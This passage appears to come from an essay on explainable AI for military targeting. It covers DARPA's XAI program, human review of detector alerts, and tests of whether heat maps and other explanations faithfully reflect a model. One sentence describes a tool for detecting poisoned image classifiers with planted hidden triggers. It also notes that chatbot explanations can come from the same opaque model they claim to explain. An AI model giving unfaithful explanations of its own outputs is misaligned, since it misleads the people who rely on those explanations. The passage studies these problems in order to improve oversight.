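Heller (2023) uses evidence of this kind to defend autonomous weapons. He argues that critics of these weapons imagine a soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, and that machines will eventually comply with the law of war better than real soldiers do. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that critics need not think people behave well in war. They argue that states wrote the law for flawed humans who, unlike machines, can understand what killing means and take responsibility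 for it.

Human error is a weak argument for leaving models opaque. Kovite hopes that explainable AI will be easier to correct than a human mind, which is a reason to require explanations from software.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, rejects the comparison. Peters accepts that people often invent reasons after the fact but argues that giving a reason commits them to acting on it later. When experimenters repeated the test with the faces, people who had missed the switch kept choosing the face they had defended rather than the one they had originally picked. In a similar experiment on political opinions, the switched opinions persisted a week later, especially among people who had argued for them. A reason invented after one decision can therefore help cause the next, partly because other people criticize anyone who ignores their own stated reasons.

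A separate program that explains an opaque model does not change how the model works. Peters imagines software that predicts whether released prisoners will offend again. The explaining program attributes a prediction to a prisoner's age, but the model relies on ethnicity, which correlates with age in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. Peters adds that an expert's hunch may come from years of training, based on reasoning the expert once understood but has since forgotten. He claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a model's, and he admits that experts also absorb prejudices.

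An analyst might tell the officer that the vehicle is a launcher because it has a tube on its back. The officer can hold the analyst to the same standard if a fuel truck with a similar shape appears tomorrow. More importantly, the officer can look for the tube in today's picture. If it isn't there, the reason is wrong, regardless of how the analyst actually formed the opinion. The officer needs evidence about the vehicle, and the psychological experiments show only that people are bad at identifying the causes of their own opinions.

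So the premise that judgment means weighing reasons still holds, provided that "reasons" means evidence for the recommendation rather than the process that produced it. This reading also makes the demand on software easier to meet, because the phrase "raised tube visible" would give the officer something to check even if the network had reacted to the gravel. Only a faithful explanation, however, would show how far to trust the score.

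### A good record as a reason

An officer can also have grounds for trusting an opaque model, just as people rely on thermometers without knowing how they work. If the detector's alerts over similar ground have been right nine times in ten, the officer has a good reason to believe the next one.

The law of war judges weapons in much the same way. Kwik and Van Engers point out that no weapon is perfectly accurate and that the law does not require one to be. The test is whether it is reliable in the conditions where people intend to use it. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. That finding concerned the rocket's performance, and nobody would need to read the launcher detector's parameters to reach a similar finding about it.

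But the tests have to resemble wartime conditions. Schwarz and Renic trace two of the accuracy figures in Heller's article to companies with products to sell. One company advertised 94.78 percent accuracy in recognizing objects. The other claimed "nearly 95%" certainty in detecting weapons, in a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is much evidence of how well a system would work on a street where people are hiding from the camera. Better testing would help, but Kwik and Van Engers cite computer scientists who argue that for complex tasks nobody can list every situation in which a system might fail.

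Nobody can compile a track record for some kinds of advice. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) studies AI that would advise leaders on whether to go to war, and compares it with cryptography. Users of a cipher know what they want from it, and they can discover that it has failed when the enemy acts on their messages. A government that strikes first because software predicted an invasion can never find out whether the invasion would have come. Engineers can test a launcher detector on photographs of known launchers, but they have no equivalent test for this kind of prediction.

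A good track record, where one exists, can justify the commander's decision to use the detector, but it does much less to justify the officer's approval of a particular box. If the record is the officer's only reason, it is an equally good reason to approve every box with the same score in the same conditions. The army could then approve those boxes automatically, without the officer looking at them, and get the same results. Relying on the record may be sensible, but the judgment took place when somebody decided to trust the detector.

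### Wood's dog

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations are useful mainly to the engineers who design a system or find out why it went wrong, and of little use to soldiers in combat. A short explanation leaves out the subtle factors that may have caused an error, while a complete one requires more time and technical knowledge than a soldier has. Wood also argues that explanations can do harm if they lead an army to believe that anyone with general training can run the system. Explainability would then become a "check box" that makes a system look safe to deploy.

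Wood thinks the relationship between people and machines matters more, and compares it to the one between a handler and a combat dog. Nobody can read a dog's mind, but a good handler knows when the dog will behave and when it may not. Wood can distinguish six ways in which his own dog, Buddy, sniffs. One of them means that Buddy knows there is food nearby and hopes to reach it before Wood does. Wood could tell a stranger that this sniffing is faster and more frantic, but the stranger wouldn't know what to compare it with. An animal psychologist might be better than Wood at explaining Buddy's behavior but worse at predicting it.

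Wood's military example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an Iranian fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. He blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units. Making the system's calculations transparent would not have fixed any of these.

Wood argues persuasively that explanations are not enough, but an officer using the launcher detector has less to go on than a dog handler. A handler watches the dog's posture and movements and quickly learns whether it has found anything. The officer sees a box, a label and a percentage, and may never learn whether the vehicle burning in the last picture was a launcher or a truck. Without that feedback, the officer may become more confident with experience but no better at judging when the detector is right. A supplier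 can also replace the network overnight, and what the officer learned from the old one may not apply to the new one.

An officer who knows the detector's usual mistakes can better judge when to rely on it, but still cannot tell a true alert from a false one when both vehicles are under the same kind of netting.

Kwik and Van Engers similarly want developers to make systems interpretable during design and testing, when engineers can still fix them, and to tell commanders about the weaknesses they find. Their example is a Patriot air-defense system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Developers had not looked hard enough for the system's weaknesses, so its operators did not know about them. Interpretability might thus help officers even if only engineers inspect the model. Buchan (2026) argues that legal reviews of new weapons can also help inform commanders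 about how to use AI lawfully.

Wood (2026) goes further and argues that people can control a system they cannot supervise by limiting in advance where and how it operates. He gives the example of a thermostat. If he sets his office to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, the adjustments it makes during the day are under his control even though he does not approve them. If the room becomes too cold for a visitor with a medical condition, he is at fault for not thinking of the visitor. Wood calls such systems "will-extending", as opposed to "will-offloading".

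Such limits can make a commander responsible for using the detector and can keep it away from regions where it performs badly, but they do not help the officer decide about a vehicle inside the permitted region. The Pentagon could remove the officer and rely on the limits alone, but if it keeps the officer to judge each target, the officer needs information on which to base that judgment.

### Acting on advice nobody understands

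Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, accept that commanders will not understand the best advice from future AI, but argue that they should sometimes follow it anyway. Andrew Hill teaches at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair is an officer at Army Cyber Command. They compare following such advice to the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in which Ulysses S. Grant proposed to leave his supply lines and march between two enemy forces. William Tecumseh Sherman expected a disaster but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell. They also cite move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in a game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a mistake, but it proved pivotal.

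Hill and Blair think an AI creative enough to find plans no human would consider will also find plans no human can easily follow. They compare the comforting explanations it may offer to telling children that Santa Claus brought the presents. In their view, commanders who insist on understanding everything may lose to an enemy who does not. In a simulated Taiwan crisis that Hill and Blair cite, leaders slowed their decisions while they questioned the system's logic.

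This argument accepts that approval without reasons falls short of judgment, but holds that the losses from requiring judgment can be too great. Its examples support that less well than they seem to. Vicksburg is famous because the plan worked, and a truly reckless plan would have looked the same to Sherman beforehand. Sherman also knew Grant and could argue with him, and Grant, who made the decision, understood the plan, whereas nobody would understand a plan from an opaque AI. AlphaGo had trained on a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, but a commander cannot replay a war thousands of times to find out whether strange advice tends to succeed.

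Hill and Blair propose a substitute for explanations. Artillery crews fire only when independently calculated solutions match within a tolerance. Similarly, several independently developed AI systems would work on the same problem, and a recommendation would reach the commander only if they agreed. If they disagreed, a person would investigate. Agreement would give the commander a reason to accept advice without looking inside any of the models, but that reason is weaker the more often the models make the same mistakes.

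### Reviewing 670 alerts

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much outside evidence can contribute. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 scenes, of which 200 hold a launcher. It finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other scenes:

True flags: 200 × 0.90 = 180

False flags: 9,800 × 0.05 = 490

Share of flags that are right: 180 / 670 = 27%

As in the search of southeast China, most flags are false because real targets are rare. Suppose one reviewer checks every flag against independent evidence, such as a drone picture from another angle. This reviewer passes 80 percent of the true flags and 20 percent of the false ones. A second reviewer sees only what the system shows and passes every flag.

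| | True flags left | False flags left | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Review with independent evidence | 144 | 98 | 60% |
| Reviewer passes everything | 180 | 490 | 27% |

Independent evidence more than doubles the share of correct flags, even if the reviewer cannot see inside the model. The model's output may well have included no reasons, but the reviewer had reasons from the drone picture. The argument against opaque recommendations therefore fails whenever a person has good evidence from another source and the time to use it.

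The improvement comes from treating true and false flags differently. Here the reviewer passes true flags at four times the rate of false ones, so the odds that a flag is right rise fourfold, from 180:490 to 720:490. A reviewer who merely distrusted the machine and rejected half of its flags at random would leave about 90 true and 245 false ones, and the share of true flags would still be 27 percent. Experiments can measure how often real reviewers accept or reject too many flags.

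Even the good review discards 36 real launchers in addition to the 20 that the detector missed, so 56 of the 200 are never identified. Of the 242 flags that pass review, 98 are still wrong. The reviewer's approval might justify sending another drone, but it would be a terrible basis for an air strike on each flag.

A famous case of this kind of review came on September 26, 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. According to Kovite, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to pass the warning on. His stated reasons were that ground radars had not confirmed the launch, that it was illogical for the United States to attack with only five missiles, and that the system was too new to trust. The missing radar confirmation was independent evidence about that particular alarm, while the system's newness was a reason to doubt all its alarms. Petrov did not need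 to know what had gone wrong inside the system. He also described a "funny feeling" in his gut, which Kovite thinks probably influenced the decision more than his stated reasons did, but anyone could still have checked whether the radars showed missiles.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the detector's. Suppose the drone flies over at the same angle as the satellite, and the netting that fooled the detector also fools the reviewer, who now passes 80 percent of the false flags as well as 80 percent of the true ones. That leaves 144 true flags and 392 false ones. The share of true flags is back to 27 percent, and the army has missed 36 real launchers without improving it. A reviewer who sees the label "missile launcher" before looking at the second picture may also be less independent, because the label suggests what to look for.

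Hill and Blair's plan to use several AI systems depends on the same assumption. Two detectors might each find 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flag 5 percent of the other scenes. If their errors are independent, they agree on 162 launchers and about 25 other scenes, so 87 percent of their joint alerts are right. If they make the same mistakes, only 27 percent are right, the same as for one detector. The commander would see two systems in agreement either way. Artillery crews work from known physics, so two crews are unlikely to make the same error by chance. But detectors from two companies may have learned from the same public pictures and may both react to the gravel.

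Review also takes time. Schwarz and Renic cite a pace of up to 80 targets an hour for people approving suggestions from modern targeting software, or 45 seconds each. At that rate, one reviewer would need more than eight hours for the 670 flags, even if a second picture of every vehicle were ready. If the reviewer could properly check only half of them and approved the rest without looking, about 162 true and 294 false flags would remain, and only 36 percent of those would be right.

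Sometimes there is no second source, for example when clouds hide the vehicle or enemy air defenses keep drones away. The officer can still refuse to approve the target, which may be right if nothing urgent depends on it. But if the vehicle could fire a missile within minutes, refusing is dangerous too, and any further reason to believe or doubt the box would have to come from the detector itself.

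## DARPA's Explainable AI program, 2017 to 2021

An officer without a second photograph has to look for reasons in whatever the detector provides. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, was trying to make such systems provide more reasons well before the Pentagon adopted its AI principles. In August 2016 it invited proposals for a program on explainable AI, known as XAI. The program ran from May 2017 to 2021, ending before large language models came into wide use.

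### What users should be able to ask

The solicitation, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes the intended user as someone who depends on a system's decisions or recommendations and so needs to understand the reasons for them. One example is an intelligence analyst whose software flags activity for a closer look. Like the officer with the launcher alert, the analyst must weed out false alarms, which DARPA noted such software often produces.

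David Gunning, the program's first manager, listed questions that users should be able to ask a system in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for bidders (Gunning 2016). The first two were "Why did you do that?" and why the system had not done something else. The others were "When can I trust you?", when the system succeeds or fails, and how to correct an error. Only the first two concern a particular recommendation. A good test record could do much to answer the questions about trust and failure.

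DARPA believed that the methods that made AI successful had also made it hard to explain. Early programs reasoned step by step with symbols that people could more or less read, and could print out those steps, but they were expensive to build and coped badly with the real world. Programs that learned from data worked better but were harder to explain. DARPA concluded that there was "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, and illustrated it with a chart. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, ranked highest for performance and lowest for explainability, while decision trees ranked the reverse.

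### Rudin's objection

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, cites DARPA's chart as an example of blind belief in a myth. Rudin pointed out that the chart contained no data and that its axes had no units. She also doubted that anyone could fairly compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Gunning had labelled the chart "notional" rather than presenting it as a measurement, but DARPA still designed the program around it. By 2019 DARPA's managers were writing that there "seems to be" a tension.

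Rudin's best-known counterexample is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A three-rule model that considers only age and the number of past crimes is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin had also helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came when the team could read a model, notice a mistake in the records and correct it.

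Later studies have mostly found that the loss of accuracy is small. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were only slightly more accurate. It also reviews a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that matched opaque models on most tests and fell behind some of them on a few. Interpretable methods can have other drawbacks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen of them on 216 data sets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train.

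These studies used tables of data, where each column has a meaning, such as a person's age, whereas a single pixel in an image means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks engineers can build some kinds of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Rudin and colleagues (2021) go further in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, writing that interpretable models can solve even the hardest vision benchmarks. DARPA's assumption was therefore too general. It is probably wrong for software that forecasts demand for spare parts, and more plausible for the launcher detector.

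Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanations as such. If an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which one. That is a serious problem for the officer, who has a single box to judge.

### Eleven teams and a psychology team

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes three strategies that DARPA funded, not all of them post-hoc. Some teams changed deep networks so that the networks learned features people could recognize. Others built interpretable models. The third strategy, "model induction", used a finished model's outputs on many inputs to build a simpler approximation of it, without examining its internal workings.

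Eleven teams each had to build a model and an interface that presented its explanations. Gunning had told bidders to expect $800,000 to $2 million per team each year, which would total about $35 million to $88 million for all eleven teams over four years. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation and worked out how to measure the quality of explanations. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

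The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In data analysis, software picks out items of interest from masses of images, video and text. Gunning and Aha give the example of a program that reports two trucks being loaded and explains what that conclusion is based on. An analyst needs the explanation to decide whether to pass the report on. In autonomy, an operator sends a simulated drone on missions, then reviews an explanation of its behavior at leisure before deciding which tasks to give it next.

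The psychology team treated satisfaction, understanding and performance separately, since users might be satisfied with an explanation without understanding the system, or understand it without performing any better. The evaluators wanted to measure all three, along with whether people knew when to trust the system, which is close to appropriate reliance. They planned to compare users who saw full explanations with users who saw partial ones or none, and with users of an ordinary system that could not explain anything. These distinctions were sensible. In experiments outside the program, Buçinca and colleagues later found that ratings of trust and preference are poor predictors of how well people decide (*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, 2020).

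### Explaining a picture

Several teams gave users a heat map, which colors the parts of a picture that most affected the model's output. A simple way to make one is to cover small patches of the picture in turn and rerun the model. Suppose the launcher detector gives the original image a score of 92 percent. The score falls only to 90 when a gray square covers the missile tube, but it falls to 41 when the square covers the gravel beside the vehicle. The software colors each patch according to how far the score fell, so the gravel turns red and the tube stays pale.

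The numbers are invented, but a map like this would give the officer a good reason to ask for another picture. It would not show how the detector had interpreted the gravel. In an example from Rudin, the heat maps supporting the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" for the same picture of a dog look almost the same. Heat maps can also fail to show what the model used, a problem that researchers have since tested directly.

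A team led by the defense contractor Raytheon BBN built a system that answered questions about pictures and explained its answers in words as well as images. The researchers first matched individual units inside the network to things people can name, such as wheels or handlebars. When the network answered a question, the system found the units that had most influenced the answer and used their labels to form a sentence, for example that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. It also highlighted the relevant parts of the picture, retrieved similar cases from the training data and gave reasons for rejecting other answers.

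An officer could do more with a sentence about the vehicle than with a red patch, because the officer can check the sentence against the picture, like an analyst's stated reason. But the method depends on finding units that correspond to something with a name, and a network may rely on patterns that have no name.

### Explaining a policy

Explaining an autonomous system usually means explaining its policy, the rule by which the software chooses an action in each situation. In the systems that DARPA's teams studied, the software learned its policy through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in which it received rewards for good results.

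Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, describe how a team at Oregon State University explained one such policy. In their game the software controls a tank surrounded by four areas and must decide which one to attack. It predicts several kinds of future reward for each choice, and the interface shows each prediction as a bar. With invented numbers, two of the choices might look like this:

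Attack the northeast: 70 for enemies destroyed − 20 for damage to the tank = 50

Attack the southwest: 90 for enemies destroyed − 55 for damage to the tank = 35

The software attacks the northeast, and the user can see that it gave up a larger gain to avoid damage. A heat map could show only that it had used information from both areas. The bars do not explain why the software predicted so much damage in the southwest, but a user who knows the game could tell that the estimate was wrong.

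A team led by the company Charles River Analytics experimented on the software instead, using a method called CAMEL that Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) explain in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*. The researchers chose concepts that a player would understand, such as the number of enemies in one part of the map. They changed one concept at a time, recorded what the software did and built a separate model of how each concept affected its actions. A user could then click on any action in a recorded game and read, for example, that the software had attacked a certain square because of the number of enemies in the top half of the map and the health of its own soldiers.

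Choosing which causes to mention was difficult, because many changes could have led to a different action. Druce and colleagues compare this to explaining why some flowers died. Either the gardener or the Queen of England could have saved them by watering them, but people blame only the gardener. The team found no general way to make software leave out the causes that people would not blame.

### What happened when people used the explanations

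Matt Turek, who managed the program in its later years, reported in 2021 that 12,700 people had taken part in its user studies. About 10,800 of them, or 85 percent, did an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call.

Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but according to Turek, explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were especially valuable in unusual cases. Explanations that took too much mental effort to interpret could make performance worse. The finding about errors is encouraging for the officer, but Turek does not give the size of any of these effects. The original plan was to test every team on common problems set by the evaluator. By 2019, Gunning and Aha were describing problems that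 the developers helped to choose, which makes it harder to compare one kind of explanation with another.

In one of the two game studies, Dodge and colleagues divided 124 people into four groups, who saw heat maps, reward bars, both or neither. Participants tried to predict each of the tank's 14 decisions before seeing it, and at the end they described how they thought the software worked. Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation described it significantly better than the group that saw neither. Predictions were very inconsistent in every group, and the team found no evidence that they improved with practice. The team concluded that neither kind of explanation was best for everyone or for every situation.

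The Oregon State team then built software that planned ahead by searching a tree of possible moves. The tree was a complete and accurate account of each decision, but it was far too large for anyone to read, so the researchers showed users part of it. They also borrowed the after-action review, which US soldiers have used since the 1970s to discuss what went right and wrong. Users predicted what the software would do, watched what it did, studied the explanation and wrote down what they had learned. People who followed this procedure found significantly more of the software's reasoning flaws, with fewer false reports, than people who had the same explanations without the procedure.

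Charles River Analytics had the program's most encouraging result for ordinary users. Participants played a small version of the combat game StarCraft II and could hand part of the fighting to an AI helper. The researchers had designed the helper to fail in about a third of the rounds. In one version, it stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. After studying CAMEL's explanations, players understood the helper better and scored higher. Some lured enemies out of the bottom left so the helper would keep fighting. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations.

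In that study, though, the researchers had planted each fault, so it followed a rule that could be stated in one sentence. Nobody knows whether the launcher detector's errors follow any such rule. An experimenter also led participants through the interface and had them read explanations aloud. Even so, some rejected correct explanations because they thought no human would have failed in that way. Others decided after a few failures that the AI was terrible, or said that it was "scared of the big enemies".

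Druce and colleagues also found that software can perform well without having a strategy to explain. They had trained a program to play the old arcade game Amidar, and it seemed to dodge enemies cleverly. When they tested what it would have done if an enemy had been elsewhere, the results were inconsistent, and they at first suspected a bug in their explanation software. They then removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, and the program's score collapsed because it had memorized good moves for familiar situations. They compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and has no idea what the character would otherwise have done. Trying to explain the program exposed a weakness that ordinary testing had missed, but the people who benefited were engineers with time to experiment.

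Other results were also useful to engineers and testers. Turek describes a tool from Carnegie Mellon University that helped people find "poisoned" image classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger that causes errors. People using the tool did better than automated detectors alone. Another technique, Guided Zoom, corrected mistakes by comparing the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the model had relied on in training. It raised accuracy on a set of aircraft pictures from 87.5 to 88.9 percent without anyone having to read an explanation.

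A study with radiologists shows why understanding the software is not enough. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained a program that looks for collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury, by showing radiologists similar scans from its training data. The radiologists predicted the program's answer more accurately than they predicted whether the patient had the condition. Similarly, an officer might be able to predict when the detector would label a vehicle a launcher without knowing whether it was one.

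### Soldiers and time pressure

Turek's totals do not separate military participants from civilians, so the number of service members is unknown. In 2019, Gunning and Aha described a plan for drone operators and analysts to evaluate one system, which a team led by the Palo Alto Research Center was developing with the Army Cyber Institute. Charles River Analytics recruited people who had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours, and the participants in one of Oregon State's later studies were university students.

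Neither game study resembled approving a target in a minute. Oregon State's participants had up to two hours for a tutorial and 14 decisions. The StarCraft players had to act quickly, but they studied the explanations between games because Druce and colleagues had judged the AI too complex to explain during play. Their result therefore supports using explanations to train people before they go on duty. An officer trained this way might learn that the detector is unreliable on gravel, but would still have no explanation of the specific box awaiting approval.

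### The toolkit and later programs

The program's most visible product is the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), free software for explaining models. Kitware, which had taken part in the program, built the first version with an extra year of DARPA funding. It then adapted the toolkit for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a set of tools for testing AI across the Pentagon. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) reports a further one-year contract worth $2.2 million.

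The toolkit's users are mostly not the people DARPA had in mind in 2016. XAITK's documentation describes its heat-map software as a tool for data scientists and developers. A tester could use it to discover that the launcher detector reacts to gravel and send the detector back for more training, which would help every officer who later used it. But in November 2024 Kitware still described a move to "more operational environments" as something its work would support, and it named no fielded system that showed these explanations to operators. It has since become harder for outsiders to check whether one exists. The Pentagon office that runs the testing tools became the Super Intelligence Office in 2026, and *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts want it to publish more about its work, as its predecessor did.

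DARPA is still funding related research a decade after the XAI solicitation. In February, DARPA (2026) presented CLARA, a program that combines machine learning with logical reasoning so that engineers can build explainability into a system from the start. This approach revives the readable reasoning steps of early AI and is closer than a heat map to what Rudin recommends. Possible uses include war games and choosing courses of action. In June, DARPA (2026) described another program, AI Forge, which will give university researchers access to some of the most advanced models. Interpretability is one of its three research areas.

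The Pentagon has since adopted large language models, which the XAI teams never had to explain. On August 31, 2026, officials announced that two more had joined Google's on the department's internal AI website (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Some of the older explanation methods do not transfer easily to these models. The launcher detector gives one score, so software can cover part of the picture and check whether the score drops. A language model might read fifty pages of intelligence reports and write a two-page plan, which no single number can capture. Methods that look inside a network also need access to its parameters, which a commercial supplier may not provide.

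Language models have made one part of DARPA's project much easier. The XAI teams spent years building interfaces that could answer a user's questions in plain English, and a chatbot does this without extra software. An officer can ask it why it did something and get a fluent answer within seconds, but the same opaque model produces that answer.

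## Tests of whether explanations match what the model computed

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful without human users, by changing the model or its input in a known way and checking whether the explanation changes as it should. The early tests concerned heat maps like those DARPA's teams showed to users. Many recent ones concern language models' written reasoning.

### How feature attribution works

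Many heat maps come from feature attribution, which divides the credit for a model's output among the parts of its input, called features. In a picture the features are usually pixels, but two features are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a simplified launcher detector receives only two numbers, one for how much of a missile tube is visible (t) and one for how much gravel is visible (g). Both run from 0 to 1, and the score in percent is:

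f(t, g) = 10 + 20t + 50g + 12tg

A picture with neither the tube nor the gravel scores 10. One with only the tube scores 30, one with only the gravel scores 60, and the officer's picture, which shows both in full, scores 92.

A gradient heat map colors each feature according to how fast the score changes when that feature changes slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write it as E(x) = ∂S/∂x, where x is the input and S is the model's score. For the officer's picture, where t and g are both 1, this gives:

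Tube: ∂f/∂t = 20 + 12g = 32

Gravel: ∂f/∂g = 50 + 12t = 62

The gravel would appear about twice as bright as the tube. But a gradient describes only small changes. If a detector's score has levelled off near its maximum, removing a little gravel barely changes the score, so the gradient is close to zero, even though removing all the gravel would make the score fall sharply.

Shapley values avoid that problem by removing features completely. They come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on games with several players, and they give each feature its average contribution:

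φ(i) = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is any group of features that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the size of that group. The value v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are present. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the group, and the first bracket is a weight that averages over every order in which the features could arrive. Two features can arrive in only two orders, so each counts for half:

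Tube: ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (92 − 60) = 26

Gravel: ½ × (60 − 10) + ½ × (92 − 30) = 56

The two values add up to 82, the difference between the officer's picture (92) and an empty one (10). The gradients add up to 94, which doesn't correspond to anything in particular.

A picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 features, which form far too many groups to try, so SHAP, a popular program for computing Shapley values, estimates the values instead. Integrated Gradients, another common method, starts from a blank picture, gradually fades in the real one and averages each feature's gradient along the way. It then multiplies each average by how much that feature changed. On the simplified detector, it also gives 26 and 56.

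These results depend on what "absent" means. The calculation above sets an absent feature to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an alternative, which is to average the score over all pictures that share the features still present. Suppose half of the pictures show both the tube and the gravel and the other half show neither. The average score is then 51. Because the two features always appear together, knowing that either is present raises the expected score to 92, and learning about the other adds nothing. Each feature now gets 20.5 points. The detector still reacts much more strongly to gravel, but an officer who saw two equal bars would conclude that it relies on both equally.

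Sarpong and Commey conclude that every feature attribution method relies on assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist so that anyone who publishes a heat map also reports the choices behind it.

### Scrambling the network

Researchers had often chosen between heat maps by how good they looked. Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests that did not depend on appearance. In the first, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. A launcher detector randomized this way would no longer recognize anything. If the heat map still highlighted the missile tube, it could not be showing what the detector had learned.

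For the second test, they shuffled all the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, so its heat maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM uses the network's last image-processing layer and produces a coarser map. Guided Backpropagation failed. It discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, which produces clean, attractive maps. Those maps hardly changed when the parameters were randomized, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without learning from data.

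Integrated Gradients gave a more confusing result. In its map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after the researchers had scrambled many of the model's layers. The map's positive and negative values were now unrelated to the original ones, but someone looking only at which areas were bright would not have noticed. Adebayo and colleagues found that the picture's own shapes dominate maps of this kind because the method multiplies the gradient by the picture. If an officer sees a launcher outlined in red, the outline may therefore mostly reproduce the photograph and provide very little information about the detector.

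Passing the tests proves that a map depends on the network's parameters, but not that it shows that dependence correctly. Failing them is not quite conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the parameter test depends on the pictures. It used artificial tasks in which the right answer was known, such as pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed the test, as did plain gradients. Explanations of ordinary photographs can't be checked this way because nobody knows what the correct map would be.

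### When methods disagree

Without a correct answer to check against, users can compare several explanation methods, but the methods may disagree about which features mattered. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one to the same prediction, and 21 had run into disagreements. One described a rejected loan application for which two explanations disagreed about whether an earlier bankruptcy had counted toward the model's rejection or against it.

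The interviews led to six measures of agreement. The simplest is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. If two methods each name the five most important patches of a picture and three appear on both lists, the agreement is 3/5. Stricter measures also require the features to be in the same order or to push the score in the same direction. Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to six explanation methods, using eight models and four data sets, and found that the methods often disagreed.

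Researchers showed 24 data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know how to choose. An officer with a minute to decide is unlikely to do better. A supplier that shows only one heat map hides the conflict from the officer but does not resolve it.

Two conflicting explanations can also both be accurate. Suppose another detector's score is 10 when there is no gravel, rises to 90 when gravel covers half the ground, and then falls, reaching 66 at 80 percent coverage. The officer's picture has 80 percent coverage. Integrated Gradients credits the gravel with +56 points because it compares the picture with bare ground, which scores 10. The gradient is negative because it compares the picture with one that has slightly more gravel, which would score lower.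 Nobody can tell from a red patch alone which comparison it represents.

### An impossibility theorem

This problem is general. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, two properties that people usually consider advantages. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the value it would have had on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

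A user who sees such an explanation may want to know whether slightly more gravel would raise the detector's score, lower it, or leave it unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the explanation may not help at all with this question. For any two ways a model could behave near the picture, there are two models that behave in those ways and receive the same value for a given feature. For example, the detector whose score peaks at 90 and falls to 66 receives +56, and so does one whose score climbs steadily from 10 to 66.

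They state the theorem in terms of a test, meaning any rule for drawing conclusions from the explanation:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how often the rule is guaranteed to detect that a model reacts to a feature, and specificity is how often it is guaranteed to report correctly that a model does not. If a rule's sensitivity is 80 percent, then for some models that do not react to the feature, it will wrongly report a reaction at least 80 percent of the time. Guessing at random, without using the explanation, could do equally well.

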